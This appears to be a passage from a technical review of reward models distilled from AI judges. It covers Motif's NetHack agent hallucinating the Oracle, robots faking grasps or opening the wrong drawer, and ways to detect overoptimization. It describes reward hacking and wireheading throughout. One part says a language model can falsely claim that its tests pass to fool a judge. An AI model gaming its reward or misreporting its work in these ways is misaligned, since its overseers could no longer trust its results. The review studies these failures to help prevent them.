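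Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used a related reward without adding a task reward. They trained a score network on a language model's comparisons of consecutive states, then rewarded the agent for the plain difference between successive scores, without multiplying the new score by γ. For an agent that discounts future rewards, this small change matters:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

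The last sum is the return from using the score itself as the reward at every step. So in an episode that never ends, the plain difference favours the same policy as the direct score, including any policy that exploits the score's errors. The difference does help when reaching the goal ends the episode. A robot that stays at a score of 0.9 gets no reward, while moving to a goal with a score of 1 earns it 0.1.

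Lin and colleagues compared the difference reward with the direct score in grid mazes and simulated robot tasks. With accurate judges, agents trained on the difference reward usually learned faster or did better in the mazes. In the mazes with locked doors, two weaker judges ranked only 54% to 65% of state pairs correctly, and neither reward worked with them. On some of the robot tasks, the direct score did better than the difference reward with the weaker judges. The researchers suspect that asking about speed in the prompt for a hopping robot led these judges to favour moving faster over simply moving forward.

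Both rewards also led to reward hacking unless the researchers added a further correction, such as a small penalty for every step. When they varied this penalty in one maze, using correct labels, the difference reward worked over a wider range of values than the direct score. With the direct score, many penalty values prevented the agent from learning.

The difference reward also helps when the judge is inconsistent. If the judge gives conflicting answers when asked repeatedly about two neighbouring states, training gives the states similar scores, so moving between them earns almost nothing. With the direct score, both states could still earn a large reward. Asking Mixtral, one of the weaker judges, five times about each pair produced the best results in all four tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. Repeated queries wouldn't correct a judge that gives the same wrong answer every time.

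For language models, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for reasoning as the potential. The potential of the question is zero, so the shaping rewards over a complete response add up to that response's score. This avoids scoring each intermediate step, but it leaves the score in the total reward, where it can affect which response training favours. If the complete response had a potential of zero, as the rule for terminal states requires, the shaping rewards would add up to zero.

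Motif's scores would make a poor potential for a different reason. They describe events, whose messages soon disappear. Suppose "The door opens." has a potential of 1 and the blank screen before and after it has a potential of 0. With a γ of 0.99, the agent gets 0.99 when the message appears and loses 1 on the next step, for a discounted total of zero. This removes the reward for the loop, but also the reward for opening a door that leads somewhere useful.

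The method suits Müller and Kudenko's robots better because an image of an open drawer keeps its high score for as long as the drawer stays open. In NetHack, the potential would need to come from captions that describe the character's situation, such as the dungeon level or the parts of the map already explored.

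## What the judge cannot see in a caption or image

A NetHack message leaves out most of what a player would want to know. An image from one camera leaves out speed, much of the depth, and anything behind the robot. A policy can exploit these gaps even when the judge makes no mistake about the captions or images it gets.

### Two states with one caption

In Motif, a game state *s* produces a caption *c*(*s*), the judge compares captions, and the reward model learns to score them. The score of a state is therefore

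$$r(s) = f(c(s))$$

where *f* is the trained network. If two states have the same caption, *f* has the same input for both and must give them the same score. A larger judge or more labels can change that score, but they can't separate the two states. (The reward can still differ, but only because Motif divides the score by the number of times the message has appeared.)

One of Motif's most preferred messages is the question of whether to eat a sewer rat corpse. In NetHack, a fresh rat corpse is food, but an old one can cause fatal food poisoning, and the message is the same for both.

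Suppose, using invented numbers, that the designers value a fresh corpse at 1 and an old one at −10, and that 95% of the corpses in the recordings are fresh. The message's average value is then 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so a score of 0.45 is right for the recordings. But suppose the agent is two steps from an old corpse and would need a 20-step fight to get a fresh one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the message's discounted score is 0.44 at the old corpse and 0.37 at the fresh one, so the old corpse looks better. If the agent goes to old corpses half the time, the message's true average value falls to −4.5, while its score stays at 0.45.

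In this example, the agent has some incentive to learn caution because it collects no more rewards after it dies, but that incentive doesn't extend to harm that doesn't shorten the episode.

The caption that different game states most often share is a blank one, so when the screen shows no message, a healthy character and one about to die get the same score. Hand-written success detectors can miss similar differences. Motif's agent falsely triggered one by having its character hallucinate the Oracle.

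### Motif's rankings, message by message

Klissarov and colleagues published the messages that scored highest and lowest with their default prompt. For the prompts that favoured gold, descending or combat, they published the messages that rose furthest in the ranking compared with a prompt without hints, so a message on one of those lists may not rank near the top.

| Message | Where it ranked | Likely problem |
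|---|---|---|
| "The door opens." | Near the top by default | Missing information: the agent may have just closed the same door |
| "You kill the newt!" | Near the top by default | Little or none |
| "In what direction?" | Rose with the gold and descending prompts | Missing information: the command and the target |
| "You can see again." | Rose with the descending prompt | Missing information: how the agent went blind |
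| "You swap places with your kitten." | Near the bottom by default | Judge error or distillation error |
| "Really attack the little dog?" | Rose with the combat prompt | Judge error caused by the prompt, and missing information about the answer |

NetHack displays the message "In what direction?" after several commands, including opening a door and kicking. Klissarov and colleagues associate the message with doors, which might lead to gold or a staircase. But the agent gets the reward when the message appears, before it has chosen a direction, so the reward at this point is the same whether the agent is about to open a door or kick a kitten.

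The question about the dog has a similar problem, because an agent that answers no gets the same reward as one that attacks. The combat prompt also made no exception for pets, and a more capable judge might follow it just as closely. Assuming the designers didn't want the agent to attack its own dog, this is still judge error, but the fix is to change the prompt.

Swapping places with a kitten is routine and harmless. The judge may have preferred other messages to this one, or the network may have learned to give the word "kitten" low scores because it also appears in messages about kicking one. As with "It's a wall.", we can't tell which from the ranking.

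Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general preference for longer messages, which they attributed to the judge. But they report it alongside the reward model's ranking, so the reward model may have contributed. NetHack joins messages when a lot happens in one turn, and a small network could learn to treat length as a sign that something important happened. Counting how often the judge chose the longer message in the original labels would help determine where the preference came from. The published lists show little sign of it, since the messages at the top and the bottom both average about 30 characters. The preference may be weak, or may mainly affect the middle of the ranking.

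A length preference would make joined messages more attractive to exploit, because each new combination already has its own count and its extra length would also raise its score.

### When the judge and the reward model read different things

Motif's judge and reward model both read the message, but in other systems their inputs differ. This creates another source of distillation error.

Suppose the judge receives the message and the character's health, but the network receives only the message. The judge prefers "The door opens." to a blank screen 90% of the time when the character is healthy, and 30% of the time when it is nearly dead. These preferences correspond to score gaps of 2.20 and −0.85. If the two situations are equally common, the network learns from an average preference of 60% and scores the message 0.41 above the blank screen in both. More labels would only bring the learned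 gap closer to 0.41.

The opposite problem arises if the judge is given captions and the network is given pixels. States with the same caption can get different scores, but the labels don't indicate which part of the picture mattered. If most doors in the recordings open onto lit rooms, the network may learn to reward lit rooms, even where there is no door.

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, trained reward models with a mismatch of this kind. Their labels came from LIV, a vision-language model that measures how closely an image matches a description of the task. They added up LIV's scores over 50-step segments and labelled the segment with the higher total as better. The reward model's input was the simulated robot's state and actions, not the images, so it could learn to reward an arm position that merely happened to get a high score from LIV.

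A reward learned from these labels alone didn't lead to meaningful success on any of five MetaWorld tasks. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to noise in LIV's labels, but they didn't test the effect of the difference in inputs separately. Filtering out labels that were implausible under the reward model didn't help, because a reward model trained on bad labels can't reliably identify them. With 1,000 human labels added, partly to adapt LIV, the robot did as well as one trained on 2,000 human labels without LIV.

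In one ablation, they removed LIV's additional training to predict which action led from one image to the next. The success rate rose and then fell, much like overoptimization. They explain that the human labels came from earlier, weaker policies, and LIV generalised poorly once the robot's behaviour had changed. They plot only the success rate, so we can't tell whether the learned reward kept rising.

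### What a single image leaves out

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had Gemini-Pro or GPT-4V compare pairs of images, and distilled the answers into a reward model that takes a single image as input. They collected new labels during training, and assumed that an image or a sequence of images is enough to show how well the task is going.

In one task, the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. In a still image, an upright pole looks the same whether it is steady or about to fall. The policy receives the pole's speed, but the reward model doesn't. This does little harm, because a falling pole soon looks worse and the agent loses reward.

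A lasting gap in what the judge can see is more dangerous. OpenAI's robot, for example, faked a grasp by blocking the camera's view. Wang and colleagues largely removed this opportunity from their three MetaWorld tasks by making the robot transparent in the images and moving the camera so that the target object was clearly visible near the centre. They made both changes to help the judge focus on the object, and didn't test the effect of either. Hiding the robot also removes useful information, such as whether it is holding anything. With a physical robot, the designers would have to edit the arm out of each image.

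The judge made more mistakes and declined to choose more often when the two images showed similar progress. The labels are therefore likely to be least reliable when the agent has to distinguish success from near-success.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the learned reward along expert attempts at the three tasks. The reward was noisy, with many small dips, but it was highest at the point of greatest progress when the robot opened a drawer or pushed a ball into a goal. This was not true when the robot swept a cube into a hole. A reward that peaks too early could teach a robot to stop short. Nevertheless, a robot trained on the learned reward did better on the sweeping task than one trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward function. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's function gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

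### The wrong drawer

Sometimes the model scores an attempt wrongly even though the image contains the necessary information. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, the camera images show which drawer the robot has opened. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the right one.

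This problem isn't limited to Robometer. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot recordings, and its own RoboReward-8B had the best overall accuracy. Luo and colleagues found that RoboReward-8B gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95. Training a policy on its scores raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. *RoboReward* reports that better accuracy on its benchmark led to better policies. That may be true in general, but RoboReward-8B's high accuracy didn't prevent this failure.

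A judge comparing images could easily cause the same problem, although neither model is a reward distilled from a judge's comparisons. The judge may prefer an image with the wrong drawer open to one with every drawer closed, because the open drawer looks closer to the goal. The Bradley-Terry model would then score opening the wrong drawer above most other failures. In the Robometer experiment, that scoring was enough to make the mistake more common.

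Visual rewards also have the opposite fault, giving different scores when the scores should be the same. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that models trained on large sets of robot demonstrations can misjudge scenes that mean the same thing but look different. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how the reward for the same robot behaviour changes when the instruction is paraphrased. The robot can't directly exploit this sensitivity to paraphrasing because it can't reword its instruction, but it may be able to change how the scene looks.

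### False positives in similarity scores

Some systems skip comparisons and distillation, and instead reward an agent when its observations resemble the instruction. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied these similarity scores in three games. They found high scores for clips played in reverse, for instructions with "do not" added, and for tasks done in the wrong order. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to take a key and leave the room, but it earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

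They compared agents that received different rewards in addition to the games' own rare rewards. Higher scores are better.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity of changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Bonus for new observations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

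The similarity rewards did worse than adding nothing, though the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small.

Huang and colleagues argue that false rewards do more harm than missing ones. To test this, they started with accurate rewards for each subgoal, then either removed some of them or kept them all and added small one-off rewards at other locations. Adding false rewards hurt more than removing accurate ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because a given percentage of the whole map probably covers more locations than the same percentage of the subgoals. The result still makes sense, because an agent that misses one reward may still find the next, while a false reward draws it to a location that doesn't help.

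Their remedy gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold that they set using correct examples. It also reduces the reward for instructions that the model often marks as complete. For the agent judged on the current frame, the one-time reward raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the full method raised it to 37.5, but in Crafter the full method lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0.

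*VLAW* (2026) describes a similar fix for a vision-language model that labels whole attempts as successes or failures. When asked for a yes or no, the model labelled too many failures as successes. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives in a check on 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this trade-off is often worthwhile.

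Distilled comparisons seem to work better than raw similarity. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on similarity scores from two standard models, CLIP and BLIP-2, solved only the pole-balancing task. The distilled reward did better on all seven tasks, and on six it matched or beat a reward learned from the benchmark's own preferences. But distillation doesn't make up for a poor judge. When Ghosh and colleagues turned LIV's similarity scores into comparisons and distilled them, the robot still failed.

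### Judging an agent by its own account

A similar problem arises when the judge reads only a language model's own summary of its work on a long task. The model can write "All the tests pass" whether the tests passed or it never ran them, and the judge sees the same text in both cases. Unlike a NetHack agent, which has to do something in the game to change its caption, the language model can change its summary just by writing something different.

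A full transcript makes false claims easier to catch, but the agent's writing style can still influence the judge. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* notes, citing research from 2025, that reward models remain vulnerable to style biases. For example, the judges in AlpacaFarm preferred longer responses and lists. Those judges compared single responses, so the effect may be larger or smaller for transcripts of long tasks.

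### Giving the judge more, or less, to see

Fuller captions are the obvious remedy for missing information. MaestroMotif used them but also made many other changes, so we can't tell from its gains over Motif how much the captions contributed.

Huang and colleagues' results are some evidence for judging an agent on changes over time. In all three games, the agent judged on changes scored higher than the one judged on the current frame. But the two reward models also differed in other ways, and both agents did worse than one with no added reward.

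A judge can also compare whole attempts, as in *VLP* (2025), which trains a model to compare videos of robots following an instruction. A video of an agent repeatedly opening and closing the same door shows repetition that isn't visible in a single message. However, the label covers only the attempt as a whole, so the reward model has to infer which steps deserved credit. Long games are also hard to fit into a prompt. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues considered full NetHack episodes impractical because models could read only a limited amount of text.

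A second camera should expose behavior that looks successful from only one angle, such as the fake grasp. Wang and colleagues used a single view, so their results don't show how much a second would help.

Luo and colleagues got their best results by removing information from the images before scoring them. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked as though the robot had opened nothing. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure of success. On the physical robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts, less than half the rate for policies trained on the ordinary Robometer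 score.

In another test of the same method, the robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. In one arrangement, ordinary Robometer training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. With the altered images, that share fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

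Luo and colleagues also describe a check that, unlike this repair, doesn't need a simulator. Before training, the designers label the starting policy's attempts by outcome and see whether a particular kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. In nine experiments, the check correctly predicted whether training on the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than training on the true one. The researchers made seven of those predictions before training. Each check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. The check can only test for failures the designers have thought to label.

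## Adding a distilled reward to a task reward

An agent trained on the sum of a distilled reward and a task reward can exploit flaws in either one. In the best-known example, from Motif, the agent exploited a flaw in the task reward.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

The Oracle lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon, but the agent gets the 50 points for finding the Oracle whenever the Oracle's symbol appears on a square next to it. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, on a task where nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched it play, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It had learned this routine instead:

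1. Stay alive, often for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold (a kind of monster) appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse straight away.
3. Start hallucinating, which makes monsters look like random creatures and characters from elsewhere in the game.
4. Stand next to a monster without attacking it.
5. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle, at which point the task counts as solved.

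The corpse is poisonous, according to NetHackWiki's *Yellow mold*, so eating it isn't an obvious choice for a weak character. The hallucination lasts 200 turns, according to Fandom.

*Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a post by D'Oro, one of Motif's two lead authors, describes the same routine. A reader replied that it shouldn't work so often, because NetHack has about 385 types of monster, and a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle would take around 137 turns next to a creature that is free to attack. The other lead author then found a second trick. Pressing Enter changes what the agent hallucinates without advancing the game's clock, so the agent can keep pressing it until the Oracle appears, and the monster never gets a turn. The environment gives a small penalty for actions that don't advance the clock, but this evidently wasn't enough to stop the agent.

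The agent exploited the task's success detector, which checks what is on the screen rather than where the Oracle is. D'Oro calls this wireheading, meaning that an agent interferes with the signal its reward depends on instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It isn't distillation error or judge error, because the detector doesn't depend on the judge.

The distilled reward taught the agent to survive and fight. It probably also helped with the routine's first steps, since it favours messages about killing monsters and eating corpses. An agent that often kills monsters and stands over their corpses is much more likely to eat a yellow mold by accident and discover the effect.

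The weights suggest that the two rewards had similarly separate roles. The task reward had a weight of 10 and the learned reward 0.1, so success was worth 500 and a new message with a score of 1 was worth 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99 (chosen here for illustration), success outweighs one such message only if it is less than about 850 steps away. When success is farther away than that, the learned reward would be the agent's main incentive to stay alive.

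### What the control experiments found

Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle and learned nothing useful. Agents trained on the learned reward alone never found it either, according to D'Oro, but they played sensibly. Klissarov and colleagues also tried adding standard exploration bonuses and a reward of 1 for every message to the task reward, but none of these led to meaningful progress.

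They then changed the detector so that success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often. This shows that the honest solution could be learned, so the original agent probably cheated because the false Oracle was easier to reach. The honest solution may still have been fragile, since in the later MaestroMotif experiments Motif reached the Oracle's level in only 2% of attempts.

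Another change was to reword the judge's prompt and leave the faulty detector in place. Under the new prompt, the judge was to give the "obvious effect" of each message, could comment on uncertainty, and had to choose the message more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Neither version of the prompt mentioned the Oracle or hallucination. The judge relabelled the same pairs, and the agent trained with the new reward went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

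When the task was to maximise the game score, performance did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that wording matters less here, because many kinds of play can earn a good score, than on tasks that define success narrowly. Comparing the prompts only on the score would not have revealed that one of them would lead to cheating on the oracle task.

This experiment compared only two wordings, so it doesn't show which change mattered, and part of the difference could be chance. Training a second reward model on the original labels, from a different random start, would show whether the hallucination routine appears reliably with that prompt. Klissarov and colleagues released the labels from both prompts, so other researchers could check which messages moved up or down between them. Using several prompts together is another possible safeguard, but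 rewording alone doesn't fix the detector.

The agent also succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently with labels from the largest judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, than with labels from the 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions. But at least with the largest judge, the agent hallucinated the Oracle in most of these successes.

### Is misalignment by composition a new problem?

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that an agent behaves in an aligned way when it optimizes either reward alone, but not when it optimizes both. They suspect the same could happen to chat assistants, which are often trained on combinations of rewards.

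In the oracle task, though, the task reward alone looked harmless only because the agent was too weak to exploit it. D'Oro acknowledges that one of the two "aligned" behaviours was incompetent. The false Oracle gives the same reward as the real one, and the agent can reach it without a dangerous journey. A skilled agent trained only on the task reward would therefore have a strong incentive to hallucinate.

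*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes an earlier argument by safety researchers that better optimization does more harm unless designers also get better at specifying goals. Meta AI, which released the environment, calls its tasks "only proxy tasks", so it isn't surprising that one could be gamed.

Combining rewards can cause a problem even when neither has a bad optimum. Suppose one reward favours detail in a chatbot's answers, another favours caution, and the chatbot can answer a medical question in three ways. The scores for these answers are invented.

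| Answer | Reward for detail | Reward for caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Short referral to a doctor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Long, evasive answer | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Training on either reward alone favours an acceptable answer, but training on their sum favours the bad one, however capable the chatbot is. This would be misalignment by composition in a stronger sense than the oracle case, where the bad behaviour already scored at least as well as the honest one under the task reward.

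Changing how the rewards are combined can help, but not with the evasive answer. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding two raw rewards tended to produce responses that scored much higher on one than on the other. Transforming each reward before adding them led to more balanced responses, because the sum then worked more like a requirement to do well on both. The evasive answer already does fairly well on both, so such a combination would favour it even more.

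Researchers could directly test the simpler explanation of the oracle case by training an agent on the learned reward until it plays well, then switching to the task reward alone. If the agent then learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the behavior would require only the skills it had already gained, not the combination of rewards. Nobody appears to have published this test.

The reworded prompt complicates the explanation a little, because it led to an agent that could find the real Oracle and didn't cheat. Which solution training finds depends on the learned reward as well as the agent's skill. The learned reward affects what the agent tries first, and once one solution reliably earns reward, the agent has little incentive to look for another. Still, the oracle case looks like an ordinary flaw in a task reward, exposed by an agent that had become good enough to find it. The term's practical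 lesson, that testing each reward separately doesn't show that their sum is safe, still holds.

### What the weights can change

Klissarov and colleagues varied the weight of the task reward only when the task was to maximise the game score. The agent scored best when this weight was about 0.1, the same as the learned reward's. As they raised it further, performance tended to fall until it matched that of an agent trained on the score alone, presumably because the learned reward had helped the agent learn to play.

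They didn't publish a similar sweep for the oracle task. According to the notes with their code, the high task weight there was meant to encourage the agent to reach the goal. We can't tell whether a lower weight would have prevented the hallucination routine or just prevented the agent from solving the task.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights decide which flaw the agent exploits. Suppose an agent can either farm trivial messages on the first level or hallucinate the Oracle. Farming earns a learned reward of 30 per episode and no task reward. Hallucinating earns a learned reward of 5 and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average task reward of 15. If *w* is the weight of the task reward divided by the weight of the learned one, the totals are

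$$\text{farming} = 30, \qquad \text{hallucinating} = 5 + 15w$$

Farming gets a higher total reward than hallucinating when *w* is below about 1.7 and a lower one above that, so changing *w* only replaces one kind of cheating with the other.

Suppose the agent can also use an honest strategy, which is to look for the real Oracle. It earns a learned reward of 20 on the way and succeeds 20% of the time, for an average task reward of 10.

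| Strategy | Total at *w* = 0.5 | Total at *w* = 2 | Total at *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm messages | **30** | 30 | 30 |
| Hallucinate the Oracle | 12.5 | 35 | **1,505** |
| Find the real Oracle | 25 | **40** | 1,020 |

The honest strategy is best when *w* is between 1 and 3. Motif's ratio for this task was 100. Such a range doesn't always exist. If the honest strategy succeeded only 10% of the time, one of the other two would beat it at every weight, and the designers would have to fix one of the rewards.

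Killing pets is one flaw that adjusting the reward weights may not fix. Agents trained on the score nearly always kill their pet, while agents trained on the learned reward do so about a third of the time. Adding the two rewards together doesn't balance these preferences, because the score rewards the kill and the median cut removes the penalty for hurting a pet, leaving nothing in the learned reward that directly opposes it.

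Keeping the negative scores would help only if they were large enough. If killing the pet earned 20 points and carried a learned penalty of 1, the learned reward would need more than 20 times the weight of the task reward for sparing the pet to yield a higher total. Motif weighted the two rewards equally on this task. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often the agent trained on both rewards killed its pet, so it is unclear how much the conflict matters in practice.

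Giving the learned reward a small weight doesn't necessarily make it harmless either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an example with three states. The agent waits in the first state for an opportunity, receives a reward of −1 in the second, and receives a large reward in the third before starting again. It can also stay in the second state, receiving −1 at every step.

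Suppose the large reward is 100 and the opportunity comes up about once in 1,000 steps. If a learned reward mistakenly gives 0.1 for the second state instead of a penalty of 1, completing the cycle earns slightly less than 0.1 per step on average, while staying in the second state earns exactly 0.1. The best policy under the learned reward is to stay in the second state forever, even though reaching the goal earns 1,000 times as much as a step there.

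### Capping or fading out the learned reward

A cap on the learned reward an agent can collect in an episode has to apply to the total, because a limit on each step's reward would still let the agent collect a small reward forever. Motif's count division doesn't cap the total, because it limits only the reward from repeats of the same message.

Suppose the designers in the Oracle example cap the learned reward at 10 per episode. Farming now earns 10, so it never beats the honest strategy of looking for the real Oracle, which earns the same learned reward plus a task reward. But the cap also halves the learned reward for the honest strategy and leaves the 5 from hallucinating unchanged. At *w* = 2, hallucinating now earns 35 and beats the honest strategy, which earns 30 but was the best strategy at this weight before the cap.

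Fading reduces the weight of the learned reward to zero during training, in the hope that the agent will keep the skills it learned from that reward but stop exploiting it. In the example, farming would eventually earn nothing. But the agent would still prefer hallucinating to finding the real Oracle, because hallucinating earns an average task reward of 15 instead of 10. Potential-based shaping has the same limitation when the best policy for the task reward is to cheat.

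The learned reward can also be faded out too late. If the agent has settled into farming messages and never reaches the Oracle in any form, removing the learned reward leaves it with nothing to learn from. If the reward is faded out too early, the agent may not have learned enough to solve the task.

On the game-score task, fading out the distilled reward would leave the agent with only the score, which has its own problems. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that new monsters keep appearing, so an agent can earn unlimited score by killing them. An agent that maximised the score perfectly would therefore never finish the game. Many score-trained agents stay on the easy levels, according to the post, although Motif's score-trained agent went down too fast. The post suggests rewarding the agent for seeing new parts of the dungeon instead, because the amount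 to see is finite.

Designers can also set the weights through training. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) does this with two levels of optimization. The inner level trains a policy on a combination of the task reward and an extra reward, and the outer level adjusts the combination to improve the policy's results on the task reward. This can reduce the influence of an extra reward that interferes with the task. It wouldn't detect the false Oracle, because the outer level measures success with the same faulty detector. Measured success would be 30% with Motif's learned reward and zero without it, so the outer level would favor keeping that reward.

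## Detecting overoptimization with fresh queries to the judge

The learned reward rises both when a policy improves and when it exploits the reward model. To help tell these apart, designers can have the judge label the policy's latest outputs and check whether the distilled reward model agrees with those labels.

### A basic test

The designers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. At each checkpoint they:

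1. draw pairs of outputs from the current policy,
2. ask the judge which output in each pair is better, using the prompt that produced the original labels,
3. count how often the reward model gives the judge's choice the higher score, and
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 on original pairs that the reward model didn't train on.

Even a good reward model doesn't reproduce every label, so the held-out original pairs serve as a baseline. The test compares verdicts rather than scores because, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

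Suppose the reward model agrees with the judge on 88% of 2,000 held-out pairs but only 61% of 400 new ones (all numbers in this example are invented). The standard error of the second figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 56% and 66%. The baseline's standard error is only 0.7 points. The fall of 27 points is more than ten times its own standard error, so chance can't explain it. A coin toss would agree with the judge half the time, and on the new pairs the reward model has lost more than two thirds of its advantage over one.

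This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the designers took 40 pairs from each of ten NetHack episodes, and results within an episode had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error would rise to 5.4 points. Taking a few pairs from each of many episodes is better.

Ackermann and colleagues considered collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but decided that human labels would be too slow and expensive. Speed and expense are much less of a problem with a language-model judge. At the labelling speed reported for Motif, its largest judge would need about 17 minutes on one GPU to label 400 pairs.

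### Which pairs to draw

Random pairs show how well the reward model does on the policy's typical outputs, but they can miss a flaw the policy has only begun to exploit. Suppose the reward model badly overrates 2% of outputs and is wrong about every pair that includes one. Only about 4% of random pairs include such an output, so agreement falls from 88% to 84.5%, a drop of less than two standard errors with 400 pairs.

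But the overrated outputs have high scores. If they are all in the top 5% by score, they make up 40% of that group. Pairing outputs from the top 5% with random ones would lower agreement to about 53%, and the designers would notice the flaw before it spread.

These pairs need a separate baseline, which the designers can get by drawing pairs from held-out original outputs in the same way. The highest-scoring outputs in any set include some that the reward model overrates by chance, which lowers its agreement with the judge. But a large difference in score usually means an easier comparison, which raises agreement.

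For a language model, the two responses the judge compares must answer the same prompt, so the designers can generate several responses to one prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. For a game-playing agent, they could sample messages in proportion to the total reward each kind contributes. A message with a modest score may matter more than the highest-scoring one if the agent sees it far more often.

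### Ties, noise and close pairs

Agreement can also fall because the new pairs are harder to judge. Suppose the judge answers "none" on 15% of the old pairs and 40% of the new ones. If these ties counted as disagreements, a reward model that matches 88% of the judge's actual choices in both sets would have an agreement rate of 75% on the old pairs and 53% on the new ones. The designers should leave ties out of the agreement rate and report how common they are. At a tie rate of 40%, they would need about 670 pairs to get 400 choices.

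Ties still need checking because, if the judge rates two outputs equally but the reward model scores one much higher, training will favour that output. Designers can compare the reward model's average score gap on new tied pairs with its average gap on tied pairs from the original data.

The judge may also answer differently when asked about the same pair twice. Suppose its two answers match on 92% of old pairs and 70% of new ones. If the judge is equally noisy on every pair within each set, a reward model that always predicted the judge's more common answer would match a single fresh answer on 96% of old pairs and 82% of new ones. After a correction for this noise, the reward model in the example agrees with the judge's more common answer on 91% of old pairs and 67% of new ones. Agreement falls by 24 points, compared with 27 before the correction, so noise explains little of the drop.

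At a temperature near zero, a judge nearly always gives the same answer to the same query, which hides this uncertainty. Swapping the order of the two outputs reveals some of it. The designers should also query the judge again about the old pairs instead of reusing the stored labels, so that both sets are labeled the same way. Otherwise, changes to the judge could skew the comparison, for example if a company has updated the model behind its service.

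A policy's outputs may also become more alike during training, so that even a good reward model has trouble ranking them. The Bradley-Terry formula can be used to check for this. If the reward model gives one output a 70% chance of winning, it should match the judge on about 70% of such pairs. Averaging these probabilities over all the new pairs gives an expected agreement rate. If the expected rate is 63% and the actual rate is 61%, agreement is low because the pairs are close. If the expected rate is 85% and the actual rate is still 61%, the reward model is misranking many pairs to which it assigns a clear winner.

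### Comparing early and late checkpoints

Agreement can be low at a checkpoint even when the policy has improved, because the reward model may be exaggerating the improvement. To check whether the policy has got better or worse, the designers can have the judge compare its current outputs with those of the starting policy, as in this invented example with 400 pairs per row.

| Training completed | Reward model prefers the current policy | Judge prefers the current policy |
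|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 84% | 69% |
| 75% | 93% | 58% |
| 100% | 97% | 44% |

Halfway through training, the reward model's scores already overstate the improvement, but the judge still picks the current policy's responses over the starting policy's more often than not. By the end, it more often picks the starting policy's. The final policy is therefore overoptimized as measured by the judge, and the designers would do best to keep the halfway checkpoint. They should also have the judge compare the halfway and final checkpoints directly, because its preferences can form cycles and it might still favor the final one.

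Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. About one test in 20 will cross a threshold of two standard errors by chance, so the designers should repeat any surprising result on new pairs before acting on it.

### What fresh queries can't reveal

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wang, Tian and colleagues call the difference between the true objective and the learned reward the "proxy gap". Suppose *r*\* is the value that the designers would give an output, *j* is the judge's and *r* is the reward model's, all on the same scale. The gap then has two parts:

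$$r^* - r = \underbrace{(r^* - j)}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(j - r)}_{\text{distillation error}}$$

Fresh queries measure only distillation error. If a robot fakes a grasp by blocking the camera, a judge that sees the same image will approve it again. The reward model and the judge could agree perfectly while every fake grasp gets a high reward.

The test also misses problems that come from adding up rewards. An agent can keep collecting reward by opening and closing the same door forever, even if the judge and the reward model agree about every message it produces.

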